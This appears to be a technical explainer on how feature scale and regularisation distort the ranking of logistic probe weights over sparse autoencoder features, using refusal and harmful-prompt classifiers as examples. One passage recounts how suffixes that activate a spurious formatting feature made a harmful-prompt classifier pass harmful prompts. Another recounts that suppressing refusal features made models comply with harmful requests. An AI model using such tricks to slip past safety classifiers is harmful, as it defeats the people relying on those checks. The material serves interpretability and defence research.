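# Feature scaling before comparing probe coefficients over sparse autoencoder features

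## What a probe coefficient over dictionary features measures

A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on a neural network's internal activations to predict some property of the input or of what the network is about to do. A language model reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words), and each layer computes a long vector of numbers, the activation vector, for every token. An ordinary probe takes that vector as its input. Another kind takes the output of a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that rewrites the activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Many dictionary entries correspond to something a person can name, such as roleplay or text about explosives. Training the probe gives each entry one weight, or coefficient. To see what the probe relies on, readers usually sort the entries by the size of their weights and look at the top of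 the list. This ranking makes sense only if the entries share a scale, and in an SAE dictionary they generally do not.

Refusal is a convenient example because a safety-trained chat model answers some prompts and declines others, so each prompt has a yes-or-no label for a probe to predict.

### From a prompt to a row of feature activations

An SAE's encoder takes the activation vector h and computes a much longer vector z = g(Wh + a), where W and a are learned and g sets most entries to zero and leaves none negative. The decoder then approximates h by adding up one fixed direction per entry, each multiplied by that entry's value in z. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, a study of Claude 3 Sonnet, training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the size of the entries, so that a few of the many entries account for the vector on any given token. Each entry is a feature, and its value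 on a token is the feature's activation. A feature "fires" when its activation is above zero.

Dictionaries can be very large. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained a classifier for malicious prompts on an SAE with 131,072 features, built for Llama-3.1-8B. After the SAE is trained, someone names a feature by collecting the texts on which it fires most strongly and summarising what they have in common. Names such as "Toxic roleplay" and "Chemical/explosive", both from Fomin's list, are therefore interpretations of examples and can be wrong.

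An SAE produces activations for every token, but a label such as "refused" belongs to the whole prompt. Pooling turns a feature's token activations into one number per prompt. For refusal, the last token is a natural choice. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) uses the activations at the token immediately before the assistant's reply, on the view that the model has committed to a response by then. Averaging over all tokens is also common, and *ICA Lens* (2026) describes it as the procedure of SAEBench, a standard benchmark for SAEs. Bricken, Marcus and colleagues compared the last token with the maximum over the prompt in *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, Anthropic's preliminary report on detecting harmful prompts about bioweapons. The maximum did better on their synthetic test sets, and the last token did better on the set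 they call "human". The maximum also gave the classifier about a hundred times as many active features per prompt as the last token did.

The pooling rule changes the feature values the probe is trained on. Suppose a feature fires on one token of a 50-token prompt, with activation 10. Its maximum and sum are both 10, its mean is 0.2, and its last-token value is zero unless it fires on the last token. A weight learned on means and a weight learned on maxima therefore refer to different quantities, even when the feature, the SAE and the prompts are the same.

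### The weight and its unit

Let z₁, z₂ and so on now stand for the pooled activations of one prompt. The probe here is a logistic regression, which adds up the weighted activations and treats the total as log-odds:

log-odds of refusal = b + w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … = b + Σ wⱼzⱼ

The odds are the probability of refusal divided by the probability of an answer, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. Log-odds of 0 correspond to a 50% probability of refusal, log-odds of 2 to about 88%, and log-odds of −2 to about 12%. The constant b is the log-odds for a prompt on which no feature fires. Training adjusts b and the weights to fit the probabilities to the labels, usually with a penalty on large weights.

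The raw coefficient w is the change in log-odds for a one-unit increase in the feature's activation, with the other features held fixed. A weight of 0.5 means that one more unit multiplies the odds of refusal by about 1.65. *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders* (Mei and Ma, 2026), a study of safety classifiers built on SAE features, describes the absolute size of w as sensitivity to a unit change in activation. It adds that a feature's contribution also depends on how far its activation moves.

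A probe coefficient measures how the probe's output changes with one feature when all the others are held fixed. The scikit-learn tutorial *Common pitfalls in the interpretation of coefficients of linear models* fits a model to wages from a 1985 survey and gets a negative coefficient for age, although wages rise with age when the two are plotted alone. The coefficient measures the difference in predicted wage between people of different ages who match on the model's other variables, such as experience and education. Similarly, a refusal probe's coefficient on an explosives feature measures the difference in output between prompts that differ in that feature and match in all the others. Such pairs may be rare in real text.

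The sign of a weight depends on how the person training the probe coded the labels. If refusal is 1 and an answer is 0, a positive weight counts towards refusal and a negative one against it. Swapping the codes flips the sign of every weight and of b but doesn't change the probe's predictions. Once the coding is known, the sign of an SAE feature's weight is fairly easy to interpret because the feature's activation is never negative. A feature with a positive weight can therefore only raise the log-odds of refusal or leave them unchanged. Coordinates of an ordinary activation vector can be positive or negative, so the sign of a weight alone doesn't show whether a coordinate raises or lowers the log-odds.

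The size of w is another matter. For any positive number c,

w · z = (w/c) · (c · z)

The size of a feature's weight in a probe depends on the feature's scale. If you multiply the feature's activation by 10 on every prompt and divide its weight by 10, the probe's predictions stay exactly the same. Similarly, timber at 4 euros per metre costs 0.004 euros per millimetre, but length matters just as much to the price in either unit.

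With two features the effect on a ranking is already visible. Take an invented probe with b = −4, a weight of 0.5 on an "explosives" feature and a weight of 4 on a "caution" feature. On some prompt the activations are 6 and 0.5. The log-odds are −4 + 3 + 2 = 1, a probability of refusal of about 73%, and "caution" has by far the larger weight. Now record the explosives feature in units ten times as large. Its activation becomes 0.6 and its weight 5, the log-odds are still 1, and "explosives" heads the list. The prompts, the labels and the predictions are all unchanged. The size of w alone therefore carries no information about a feature's importance. (This holds for a probe whose weights are already fixed. Retraining on rescaled features under a penalty can give a different probe.)

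The unit of an SAE feature is partly a matter of convention, because doubling the encoder's output for a feature and halving its decoder vector leaves the reconstruction unchanged. *Scaling Monosemanticity* fixes the unit by defining the feature activation as the encoder output multiplied by the length of the decoder vector. A probe trained on the same SAE's unscaled encoder outputs would use different units.

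Fomin lists the features that added most to the classifier's score for one jailbreak prompt, a request about energetic materials framed as a creative writing game. "Harmful AI responses" has a weight of 17.55 and an activation of 0.77, and adds 13.44 to the log-odds. "Non-English/encoding" has a weight of 1.77 and an activation of 6.09, and adds 10.79. The two features add similar amounts even though the first weight is about ten times the second.

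### Why people read the weights

Probes over named features are attractive because a person can inspect them. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) instead uses probes over 16 principal components of the activation vector at the last prompt token, the 16 directions along which the vectors vary most, to distinguish refusals from wrong answers on factual questions. Such a probe can predict well, but a reader learns very little from a large weight on the fifth component, because that component has no name.

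Bricken and colleagues inspected the most important features of their bioweapons classifier and often found one with a large negative weight, which counts towards "harmless" in their coding. It fired on instructions about academic formatting, such as a word count or italics for headers, which have nothing to do with whether a request is dangerous. In three of their synthetic datasets the feature fired on 10–15% of examples, and most of its activity fell on harmless ones, so the classifier had learned an accidental correlation in the data. They then wrote three suffixes that strongly activate the feature and attached each to 300 harmful prompts. The classifier labelled almost all of the 900 resulting prompts harmless, and a classifier trained on ordinary activation vectors failed in the same way. An attack they built from the ordinary classifier's largest weights worked far less well.

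Fomin also started from the weights, ranking features by the absolute value of w and examining the top 50. For 14 of them, the weight fell to half or less, or changed sign, when the probe was trained without one of the 18 datasets. This suggests that those features tracked where a prompt came from more than whether it was malicious. Both inquiries found something real, but both started from a list of features with large weights, and which features make that list depends on the units each feature is measured in.

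In *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025) studied refusal in two chat models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, using published SAEs for both. They computed a refusal direction, the difference between the average activation vectors on harmful and harmless instructions. In each layer they kept the ten features whose decoder directions lie closest to it, and from these picked those with the largest estimated causal effect on whether the reply opens with "I", as in "I am sorry". They did this for seven categories of harmful request and kept the features that appeared in all seven, which left 7 features for Gemma and 10 for Llama. Suppressing these shared features made the models comply with harmful requests much more often than suppressing features specific to one category did.

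Yeo and colleagues then trained a probe on the activations of the shared features alone. The training data were plainly worded harmful and harmless prompts from WildJailbreak, a synthetic dataset, so the labels recorded harm and not refusal as such. The test combined held-out plain prompts with harmful prompts that someone had reworded to look innocent and that had got past the model. Average accuracy was 0.86 on Gemma and 0.75 on Llama, against 0.68 and 0.51 for a "dense" probe trained on the whole activation vector. (The order is not general: on Llama-3.1-8B, Fomin's dense probe beat the SAE one.)

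Most of the gap comes from the reworded prompts, where the Llama probe on the chosen features scored 0.66 and the dense probe scored 0.03. Yeo and colleagues expected a probe that had isolated refusal to call these prompts harmless, because the model had answered them, but the dense probe called nearly all of them harmful. Their control probe on random features fits this reading of the scores. On Gemma, it scored 0 on the plain prompts and 1.0 on the reworded ones, as a probe would if it always answered "harmless". So the result is decent evidence that the chosen features follow what the model does with a request, even though the training labels described the request itself.

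Yeo and colleagues report this probe's accuracies but not its weights. Anyone who repeated the experiment could easily rank the weights of its 7 or 10 inputs, but the ranking would depend on the unit of each activation. Researchers have three main remedies. Per-feature z-scoring subtracts each feature's mean and divides by its standard deviation before training, so that each weight corresponds to a change of one standard deviation in the feature. The text probes in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) use this method. Dividing by the maximum makes each weight correspond to a change from zero to the feature's largest activation. *ESSI* (2026), a method for finding the SAE features that match a concept in images, scales features this way. The third remedy multiplies the raw weight by a typical activation of the feature, which gives the amount the feature typically adds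 to the log-odds.

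## Why feature activations differ in scale

Z-scoring uses a feature's standard deviation, range scaling uses its maximum, and calculating its typical contribution uses its average activation. These statistics vary widely between features of a single SAE because some features fire often and others almost never, and some have much larger activations than others. Two features can have the same average activation even if one fires weakly on half of all prompts and the other fires strongly on one in a thousand.

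### Firing frequency, size when firing and the upper tail

Let p be a feature's firing frequency, the share of examples on which its activation z is above zero. Let m and s be the mean and standard deviation of z over those examples only. On all other examples z is exactly zero, so

mean of z = p·m

The variance is the mean of z² minus the square of the mean. When the feature fires, z² averages m² + s², so over all examples it averages p(m² + s²). Subtracting p²m² gives

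variance of z = p·s² + p(1 − p)·m²

The term p·s² comes from differences among the firings. The term p(1 − p)·m² comes from the jump between silence and firing, and it remains even if the feature always fires with the same strength. For a rare feature p² is negligible, which leaves a simple approximation for the standard deviation σ:

σ ≈ √p · √(m² + s²)

So if one feature is a hundred times rarer than another and fires with the same strength, its mean is a hundred times smaller and its standard deviation about ten times smaller. (Rarity also affects the weight that a penalised probe learns.)

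In an invented example, an "explosives" feature fires on 0.1% of prompts with m = 10 and s = 5, and a "politeness" feature fires on 40% of prompts with m = 2 and s = 1. The explosives feature is five times as strong when it fires, but because it fires so rarely, its standard deviation across all prompts is only 0.35, compared with 1.17 for politeness, and its mean is 0.01, compared with 0.8.

The maximum M depends on the upper tail of the activations, which p, m and s don't determine. A feature that always fires with the same strength has M = m. If the strengths instead follow an exponential distribution, with many weak firings and a few strong ones, the expected maximum is about 5.2 times m after 100 firings and 9.8 times m after 10,000. A common feature therefore tends to get a larger M than a rare one with the same distribution of strengths, because the reference set (the data used to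 compute these statistics) contains more of its firings.

### What a unit-length decoder fixes

Part of the difference in scale could be an accident of training, since an SAE can produce the same reconstruction with larger activations and a shorter decoder vector. *Aligned Training* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) explains that when training penalises the sum of the activations, the SAE could make the penalty arbitrarily small by shrinking the activations and lengthening the decoder vectors, with the same features still firing. The paper describes two common solutions. Some SAEs reset every decoder vector to length one after each training step. Others multiply each activation in the penalty by the length of its decoder vector, which removes the incentive to shrink activations but still lets the lengths vary.

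When decoder vectors have unit length, an activation of 5 adds a vector of length 5 to the reconstruction, whichever feature it belongs to. *Scaling Monosemanticity* defines a feature's activation as the encoder output multiplied by the length of the feature's decoder vector, which gives the same unit when decoder lengths vary.

Scaling decoder vectors to unit length removes an arbitrary factor, but it doesn't put the features on a common statistical scale. Multiplying activations by a positive constant leaves zeros at zero and nonzero values nonzero, so p stays the same. The constant multiplies m, s and M alike, so a feature with a long upper tail still has one. The convention doesn't push two features towards the same m or M. The explosives and politeness features above could both have unit-length decoder vectors and still have standard deviations of 0.35 and 1.17.

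Activation sizes also depend on the SAE's training, even when the decoder vectors have length one. *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) describes an effect called shrinkage. A penalty on the sum of activations pulls each activation towards zero while the reconstruction error pulls it up, and the resulting activations are systematically too small. The paper's gated SAE computes whether a feature fires separately from how strongly it fires and applies the penalty only to the first computation, which largely removes the effect. Activation sizes also depend on preprocessing. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* notes that OpenAI's SAEs for GPT-2 centre and normalise each token's activation vector before encoding it, so their activations are in units of the normalised vector. Comparing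 activation sizes across SAEs therefore tells you very little. Kazei reports a refusal-related feature with a mean activation of 268 on refusals, whereas the two activations quoted earlier from Fomin's classifier were 0.77 and 6.09.

### Activation grows with the length of the input vector

Most SAE encoders score a feature by the inner product of its encoder vector w (not the probe's weight) and the activation vector h. The inner product equals ‖w‖ · ‖h‖ · cos(w, h), where ‖w‖ and ‖h‖ are the vectors' lengths and the cosine measures how closely the two vectors align in direction. If h doubles in length without changing direction, the inner product doubles.

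The language model makes little use of an activation vector's length, because most modern transformers rescale the vector before each layer's components process it. In *Size Doesn't Matter*, Naihin and Stambler (2026) swapped either the directions or the lengths of activation vectors between random pairs of tokens. Swapping directions changed the model's output distribution 219 times as much as swapping lengths.

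They then trained a standard SAE with 65,536 features on layer 18 of Qwen3-8B, along with alternatives whose score is the cosine multiplied by a learned power of the input's length. An exponent of 1 gives the inner product, and an exponent of 0 ignores length. When all features shared one exponent, it settled at about 0.26 in training, so doubling the input's length raises the score by only about 20%, apart from the encoder's constant term. The accuracy of the single best feature, averaged over eight classification tasks, rose from 0.67 to 0.81. On sentiment, however, the standard SAE beat the version with a separate exponent for each feature.

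In the standard SAE, 55,789 features had no close counterpart in the cosine-scored one, and 86% of their firings fell on the quarter of tokens with the longest vectors. When these features fired on such tokens, their activation averaged 48 times the mean over all tokens. That ratio probably overstates the effect of length. If the overall mean includes tokens on which a feature doesn't fire, a feature that fires with constant strength on one token in 48 would produce the same ratio even if vector length had no effect. The 86% figure is stronger evidence that length matters. Still, a language model could describe the standard SAE's features about as successfully as the cosine-scored SAE's, and Naihin and Stambler acknowledge that the unmatched features may carry information their tasks didn't test.

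A large m or M can therefore come from a few tokens with very long vectors, whatever their content. In some models the first token is the main cause. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* reports that in Llama-3.1-8B a single direction accounts for 97% of the variance of the activation vectors, but only 3% when the first position is excluded. Anyone computing maxima over whole prompts for such a model should probably exclude that position too.

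### How widely firing frequencies vary

In a TopK SAE, which keeps only the k largest activations on each token, k and the number of features almost entirely determine the average firing frequency p. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) gives an upper limit of N·k firings over N examples. Dividing by N and by the number of features shows that the average p is at most k divided by the number of features. For k = 64 and 16,384 features, this is 0.39%. The design doesn't determine how the firings are distributed among the features.

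In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs with exactly these settings on layer 7 of GPT-2. All 96 used the same data in the same order and differed only in their random starting weights. A feature counted as stable if at least 95% of the other SAEs contained one with a similar decoder direction (a cosine of 0.7 or more), and as unstable if at most 5% did. On held-out text, stable features fired on 0.44% of tokens on average and unstable ones on 0.18%. This difference alone would make the standard deviation of a typical stable feature about 1.6 times that of an unstable one. The appendix also shows more very large values of m among the stable features.

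That compares two group averages, and individual features differ far more. *ContextBench* (2025), a benchmark for writing text that activates a chosen feature, selected 205 features from two open suites, Gemma Scope and Llama Scope. It discarded features that fire more than 2% of the time or less than 0.001%, as too close to always on or never on. The highest frequency it allowed is still 2,000 times the lowest. If two features at these limits had activations of the same size when they fired, their standard deviations would differ by a factor of about 45.

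Features above the 2% limit matter too. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) studied "dense" features, those that fire on more than 10% of tokens, mostly using the Gemma Scope SAEs for Gemma 2 2B. At layer 25, one feature that affects how likely the model's next token is to begin with "R" fires on 16% of tokens, while a similar feature for "Br" in the same SAE fires on 0.6%. If both had the same activation whenever they fired, the R feature's standard deviation would be about five times as large.

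Dense features seem to reflect structure in the model's activations rather than an accident of SAE training. Sun and colleagues removed the directions spanned by the dense features from the activation vectors, and a new SAE trained on what was left had very few dense features. Removing the directions spanned by an equal number of non-dense features had no such effect. Some dense features track a token's position in the text, and others distinguish nouns and verbs from function words. A refusal probe that uses every SAE feature will therefore probably include inputs that are active on a large share of prompts and have no obvious connection to refusal.

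In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, Zhang and Wang (2026) measured how much of the total activation comes from such common features. Across hundreds of SAEs with 4,000 to 128,000 features, the ten that fire most often supplied a median of 7.8% of the activation on each input, and in some SAEs more than 30%. Even in the smallest SAEs, ten features are only 0.25% of all features. Frequency alone could produce the median figure. If about 100 features fire with equal strength on each token, ten that are always on supply 10% of the activation.

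### Pooling changes the numbers again

These frequencies are per token, but a refusal probe takes one number per prompt, so p, m and M have to be computed after pooling. If a feature fires on 0.2% of tokens, always with activation 5, and we assume for simplicity that tokens are independent, the chance that it fires at least once in a prompt of L tokens is 1 − 0.998^L. The table gives p and m for short and long prompts.

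| Pooling rule | p, 50 tokens | p, 500 tokens | m, 50 tokens | m, 500 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last token | 0.2% | 0.2% | 5 | 5 |
| Maximum | 9.5% | 63% | 5 | 5 |
| Mean | 9.5% | 63% | 0.10 | 0.016 |
| Sum | 9.5% | 63% | 5.2 | 7.9 |

Real firings cluster, since a text about explosives activates the explosives feature on many tokens. The true prompt-level frequencies would therefore be lower than these. Taking the maximum would still raise the frequencies, which fits the hundredfold increase in active features that Bricken and colleagues saw when they replaced the last token with the maximum. When activations vary in size, taking the maximum also raises m, because it picks the largest of several firings.

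*Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability* (2025) keeps the N largest activations on each token and sums them over the whole text. A feature's average over prompts therefore grows in proportion to their length, so the feature partly measures prompt length. Keeping only the N largest activations also favours features with a large m, because a feature with small activations is rarely among them.

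### The same feature on different prompts

A feature's firing frequency also depends on which prompts are in the reference set. In Kazei's study, the refusal-related feature fires on 100% of the refusals and 49% of the wrong answers. Over the refusals alone, p = 1, so the term p(1 − p)·m² is zero and the standard deviation is s. Over an equal mixture of refusals and wrong answers, p is about 0.75. If the feature's mean size when firing is 268 in both groups, the term then makes the standard deviation at least 117.

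The difference between harmful prompts and general text can be much larger. If an explosives feature fires on 30% of harmful prompts and 0.1% of ordinary ones, it fires on about 15% of prompts in a training set that is half harmful, but on only about 0.4% in traffic where 1% of prompts are harmful. If the standard deviation of its nonzero activations is half their mean in both cases, its overall standard deviation is almost six times as large in the training set.

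Scale can matter before a probe is trained, because researchers often choose the probe's input features by comparing mean activations. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) ran 11,000 prompts, half of them harmful, through an SAE for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and kept the features whose mean activation differed by more than 0.1 between the two halves. This left 25 features with a higher mean on harmful prompts and 50 with a higher mean on harmless ones. A feature's mean activation is p·m, where p is how often it fires and m is its mean activation when it fires. A feature with m = 10 in both halves therefore passes if its firing frequencies differ by more than one percentage point, whereas a feature with m = 0.5 needs a difference of more than 20 points. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) instead looks for refusal features by measuring separately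 how often a feature fires on refusal tokens and how strongly it activates when it fires.

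## How the probe's penalty depends on feature scale

A feature's scale also affects the weight a probe learns for it. Suppose you want to know how much the log-odds of refusal change per standard deviation of each feature. You could train a probe on the raw activations, then multiply each weight by its feature's standard deviation. Or you could divide the activations by their standard deviations first, train on the result and read off the weights. The two procedures usually give the same answer without a penalty, but they produce different probes when there is one.

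### Scaling before training and scaling after it

Let d be a feature's divisor, for example its standard deviation, and let u be the weight that a probe learns on the scaled activation z/d. The equivalent weight on the raw activation is w = u/d, so probes on raw and scaled features can make the same predictions. Without a penalty, training therefore gives the same best fit to the labels in both cases. If only one set of weights achieves that fit, then u = d·w, so multiplying the raw weight by d after training gives the same result as scaling the feature before training.

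SAE probes often don't meet that condition. When a probe has more features than training prompts, many sets of weights can fit equally well. When some combination of features separates refusals from answers perfectly, logistic regression has no best finite weights, because scaling up the weights that separate them always improves the fit. Both problems are likely with tens of thousands of features and a few thousand prompts, so SAE probes usually need a penalty.

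On scaled features, an L1 penalty (the lasso) adds λΣ|uⱼ| to the training loss, and an L2 penalty (ridge) adds (λ/2)Σuⱼ², where λ sets the strength. Substituting u = d·w gives the same penalties in terms of the raw weights:

L1: λ Σ dⱼ|wⱼ|  L2: (λ/2) Σ dⱼ²wⱼ²

*The Choice of Normalization Influences Shrinkage in Regularized Regression* (Larsson and Wallin, 2025) uses this equivalence to replace feature scaling with separate penalties for each feature. In the earlier example, the explosives feature had a standard deviation of 0.35 and the politeness feature 1.17. Standardising them before training makes the L1 penalty on a raw politeness weight 3.3 times as large as on the same raw explosives weight, and the L2 penalty 11 times as large. Without standardisation, the two penalties are equal. Multiplying the weights by 0.35 and 1.17 after training only changes the units of the reported weights.

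If every feature is multiplied by the same constant, adjusting λ can keep the probe's predictions the same. For example, if all activations double, λ must double under an L1 penalty or quadruple under L2. A search over λ can therefore correct for a common factor, such as the overall size of an SAE's activations, but not for differences in scale between features, because λ is the same for all of them.

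Centring, the other half of z-scoring, matters much less. Subtracting a constant c from a feature changes its part of the log-odds from w·z to w·z − w·c. If the probe has a constant b that isn't penalised, b absorbs the difference and the weights stay the same. An official scikit-learn example of L1 logistic regression standardises the features to "make the coefficients comparable" and then drops b on the grounds that the data are centred. This would be risky for a refusal probe, because without b a prompt with average activations on every feature always gets log-odds of 0, a 50% probability of refusal, even if the model refuses only one training prompt in ten. Centring also turns every zero into a nonzero number, which makes a large table of SAE activations much bigger to store. Dividing by the standard deviation without centring avoids this and, with an unpenalised b, gives the same weights.

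### Rare features under ridge and lasso

Larsson and Wallin worked out what a penalty does to features that take only the values 0 and 1. An SAE feature that always fires with the same strength is of this kind, apart from its unit, and the share of ones, q, is then its firing frequency. The variance of such a feature is q − q². Their analysis uses squared error instead of logistic loss and assumes that the features are uncorrelated. Under these assumptions each weight has a closed form. Write n for the number of examples, V for the feature's variance and w* for its true weight, taken as positive. If the labels contain no noise,

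ridge: w = w* · nV / (nV + λd²)

lasso: w = w* − λd / (nV), or 0 if this is negative

nV is the sum of the feature's squared deviations from its mean, and it measures how much the data constrain the weight. With 1,000 examples, it is 250 for a feature that is on in half of them, 9.9 for one that is on in 1%, and about 1 for one that is on in a single example. Without scaling (d = 1), the penalty stays fixed while nV falls, so the rarer a feature is, the more the penalty shrinks its weight.

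The ridge formula also shows how to make the shrinkage equal. It depends only on the ratio of d² to V, so d must be proportional to √V, the standard deviation. For the lasso the ratio is d to V, so d must be proportional to the variance itself. The reason for the difference is that the ridge penalty on a raw weight grows with the square of d, and the lasso penalty grows with d. Larsson and Wallin write the divisor as d = (q − q²)^δ, which turns the formulas into

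ridge: w = w* · n / (n + λ(q − q²)^(2δ−1))

lasso: w = w* − λ / (n(q − q²)^(1−δ)), or 0 if this is negative

Setting δ = 0 leaves the features unscaled, as does dividing a 0/1 feature by its maximum. Setting δ = ½ divides by the standard deviation, and δ = 1 by the variance. The dependence on q disappears at δ = ½ for ridge and at δ = 1 for the lasso. The table applies the formulas to features with a true weight of 1, using n = 1,000, λ = 10 for ridge and λ = 5 for the lasso.

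| Penalty and divisor | q = 0.5 | q = 0.01 | q = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ridge, no scaling | 0.96 | 0.50 | 0.09 |
| Ridge, standard deviation | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Ridge, variance | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Lasso, no scaling | 0.98 | 0.49 | 0 |
| Lasso, standard deviation | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| Lasso, variance | 0.995 | 0.995 | 0.995 |

The third row looks perfect only because dividing by such small variances makes the penalty very weak at this λ. With a larger λ, variance scaling under ridge would shrink common features more than rare ones.

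In the first row, three features with the same true weight get fitted weights that differ by a factor of more than ten. Rescaling the weights after training doesn't correct this. The rarest feature has a standard deviation of 0.032 and a fitted weight of 0.09. Multiplying them gives a standardised coefficient of 0.003, whereas standardising before training gives 0.031. The unscaled lasso sets the rarest feature's weight to zero, which rescaling can't change.

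No single divisor works for the elastic net, which combines L1 and L2 penalties, because L1 requires d proportional to the variance and L2 requires d proportional to the standard deviation. Larsson and Wallin instead leave the features unscaled and multiply each feature's two penalties by its variance. In the noiseless case, the weight is then (w*n − λ₁)/(n + λ₂), whatever the value of q. The same problem affects probes over SAE features when they combine the two penalties, as in the post *Making Linear Probes Interpretable*, where the ratio of L1 to L2 can vary with the concept.

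### Activations that aren't simply on or off

Most SAE features also vary in strength when they fire. The two formulas in terms of V still hold for them, because their derivation needs only the variance. Under ridge, dividing by the standard deviation still shrinks all weights by the same proportion. It also removes the unit, because the standard deviation has the same unit as the activations.

Dividing by the variance doesn't remove the unit. If the activations are ten times larger, the variance is a hundred times larger, so the scaled feature is ten times smaller. SAE features should therefore be in a common unit before the lasso result is applied to them. If a feature fires with probability p and has strength m whenever it fires, dividing by m gives a 0/1 feature with variance p(1 − p), so the total divisor for the raw activation is p(1 − p)·m. For a rare feature, this is almost the same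 as the mean activation, p·m.

Dictionaries also contain dense features, whose activations behave more like a continuous measurement than a 0/1 switch. Larsson and Wallin show that treating the two kinds fairly under the lasso requires deciding how many standard deviations of a continuous feature count as equivalent to switching a 0/1 feature on. They use two, following the statistician Andrew Gelman, but recommend choosing the number from knowledge of the data. Standardising the continuous features while leaving the 0/1 features unscaled implicitly sets this number to four for a 0/1 feature that is on half the time. Under ridge, standardising both kinds makes them comparable whatever number you choose.

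The pooling rule can affect shrinkage as strongly as rarity does. The earlier feature fires on 0.2% of tokens, independently and always with activation 5. Over prompts of 500 tokens, its variance is about 5.8 under maximum pooling and about 0.0001 under mean pooling. With 1,000 prompts and λ = 10, unscaled ridge keeps 99.8% of the true weight on the maximum but only 1% on the mean. A smaller λ would fix this if every feature had the same small variance, but in a real dictionary the variances differ, and a λ small enough for the rare features leaves the common ones almost unpenalised.

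### The cost in noise

When labels are noisy, shrinking rare features less makes their estimated weights more variable. If a feature is on for only one example in 1,000, its weight is estimated from that one label, including its noise. Larsson and Wallin prove that, under the lasso, the variance of the estimated weight falls to zero as a feature becomes extremely unbalanced if δ is below ½, and grows without limit if δ is ½ or more. Under ridge, the threshold is ¼. The divisors that remove the bias against rare features therefore also make their weights unreliable.

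Their formula for the probability that the lasso gives a feature a nonzero weight shows another side of the problem. For a feature with no true effect, and normally distributed noise with standard deviation σₑ, the formula reduces to

2Φ(−λ(q − q²)^(δ−½) / (σₑ√n))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. At δ = ½ the term in q disappears, so standardisation gives every useless feature the same chance of selection, however rare it is. Take n = 1,000, σₑ = 0.5 and λ = 50. That chance is then 0.16%. Now divide by the variance instead, and double λ so that a feature that is on half the time keeps the same 0.16%. A useless feature with q = 0.01 now has a 53% chance of selection, and one with q = 0.001 has an 84% chance. In an SAE dictionary with tens of thousands of rare features, this would fill the probe with accidental ones. Standardisation therefore seems the better default for an L1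 probe over SAE features, even though it still shrinks the weights of rare features too much.

Larsson and Wallin simulated noisy data with 500 observations and 1,000 features. They gave the first 20 features a true weight of 1 and the rest a weight of 0, and raised q across the 20 from 0.5 to 0.99. With an intercept, a feature that is on 99% of the time behaves like one that is on 1% of the time. Without scaling, the lasso consistently gave the most unbalanced of the 20 a weight of zero. Larger values of δ made the estimates for unbalanced features noisier, as the theory predicts. Adding correlation between features didn't change the bias, which is reassuring because the formulas assume uncorrelated features and SAE features often fire together.

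In a separate simulation that counted selection errors, scaling by the variance selected more of the true features but also more false ones.

The same thing happens with real data. Larsson and Wallin fitted the lasso to four standard datasets, once after standardisation and once after dividing each feature by its maximum absolute value, and converted the weights back to the original units. The first features to enter the model differed between the two versions. On triazines, a pharmaceutical dataset, the five features with the largest weights after standardisation all had zero weight after division by the maximum. On w1a, five weights between 1.4 and 1.8 became 0, 0.78, 0.63, 0.08 and 0. The two versions differed less on a1a, where the largest weight was 0.54 both times and the others all kept their signs.

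Their experiment on Boston house prices is the closest comparison for a ranking of features. They turned each of the 13 features into a yes-or-no variable, fitted an unpenalised regression and ranked the features by its coefficients. Then they compared this ranking with the order in which features entered the lasso. The rank correlation was 0.73 after scaling by the variance, 0.57 after standardisation and 0.50 without rescaling. These results fall in the order the theory predicts, but they come from only 13 features. The regression ranking is also based on the effect of switching a feature from no to yes, so a reader who cares about effects per standard deviation would need a different one.

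Prediction error is a poor guide to which weights to trust, because probes that predict equally well can rank their features differently. In Larsson and Wallin's tests on real data, the best scaling for prediction varied with the dataset and the penalty, and on one dataset almost any scaling predicted well.

### What changes under logistic loss

Larsson and Wallin prove their theorems for squared error, but a refusal probe usually minimises logistic loss, which has no closed-form solution. They argue that the results should carry over because logistic regression also uses a weighted sum of the features. However, their logistic regression experiments measure prediction error and don't directly test how much the coefficients of rare features shrink.

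Near the fitted coefficients, a probe's logistic loss behaves like a squared error that weights each prompt by P(1 − P), where P is the predicted probability of refusal. This weight is at most ¼, so a given λ shrinks a coefficient at least as much as a λ four times larger would under squared error. The weight is close to zero for prompts that the probe classifies confidently. Shrinkage therefore depends on which prompts a feature fires on as well as how often it fires, and dividing by the ordinary standard deviation no longer equalises shrinkage exactly.

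Rare features raise a further problem, because they often fire on only one class. Suppose a feature fires on three prompts, always with activation 1, and the model refuses all three. A larger weight always fits these prompts better, so only the penalty limits its size. With a ridge penalty of λ = 1, and if the rest of the probe puts these prompts at log-odds of 0, the best weight is about 0.88, so firing multiplies the odds of refusal by about 2.4. Measuring the same feature in units ten times smaller raises its activation to 10. The best weight falls to about 0.42, but firing now adds about 4.2 to the log-odds, which multiplies the odds by about 70.

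Under L1, scale also affects whether a feature enters the probe at all. Start with a probe that has only the constant b. A feature stays at zero unless

n · π(1 − π) · |Δ| > λ

where π is the share of refusals and Δ is the difference between the feature's mean activation on refusals and on answers. With 1,000 prompts, half of them refusals, and λ = 10, the difference must exceed 0.04. A feature that fires only on refusals, with strength 10, passes if it fires on at least 3 of the 500. A feature with strength 2 has to fire on at least 11. Standardising first replaces Δ with Δ/σ, which no longer depends on the unit.

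### How researchers fit probes over SAE features

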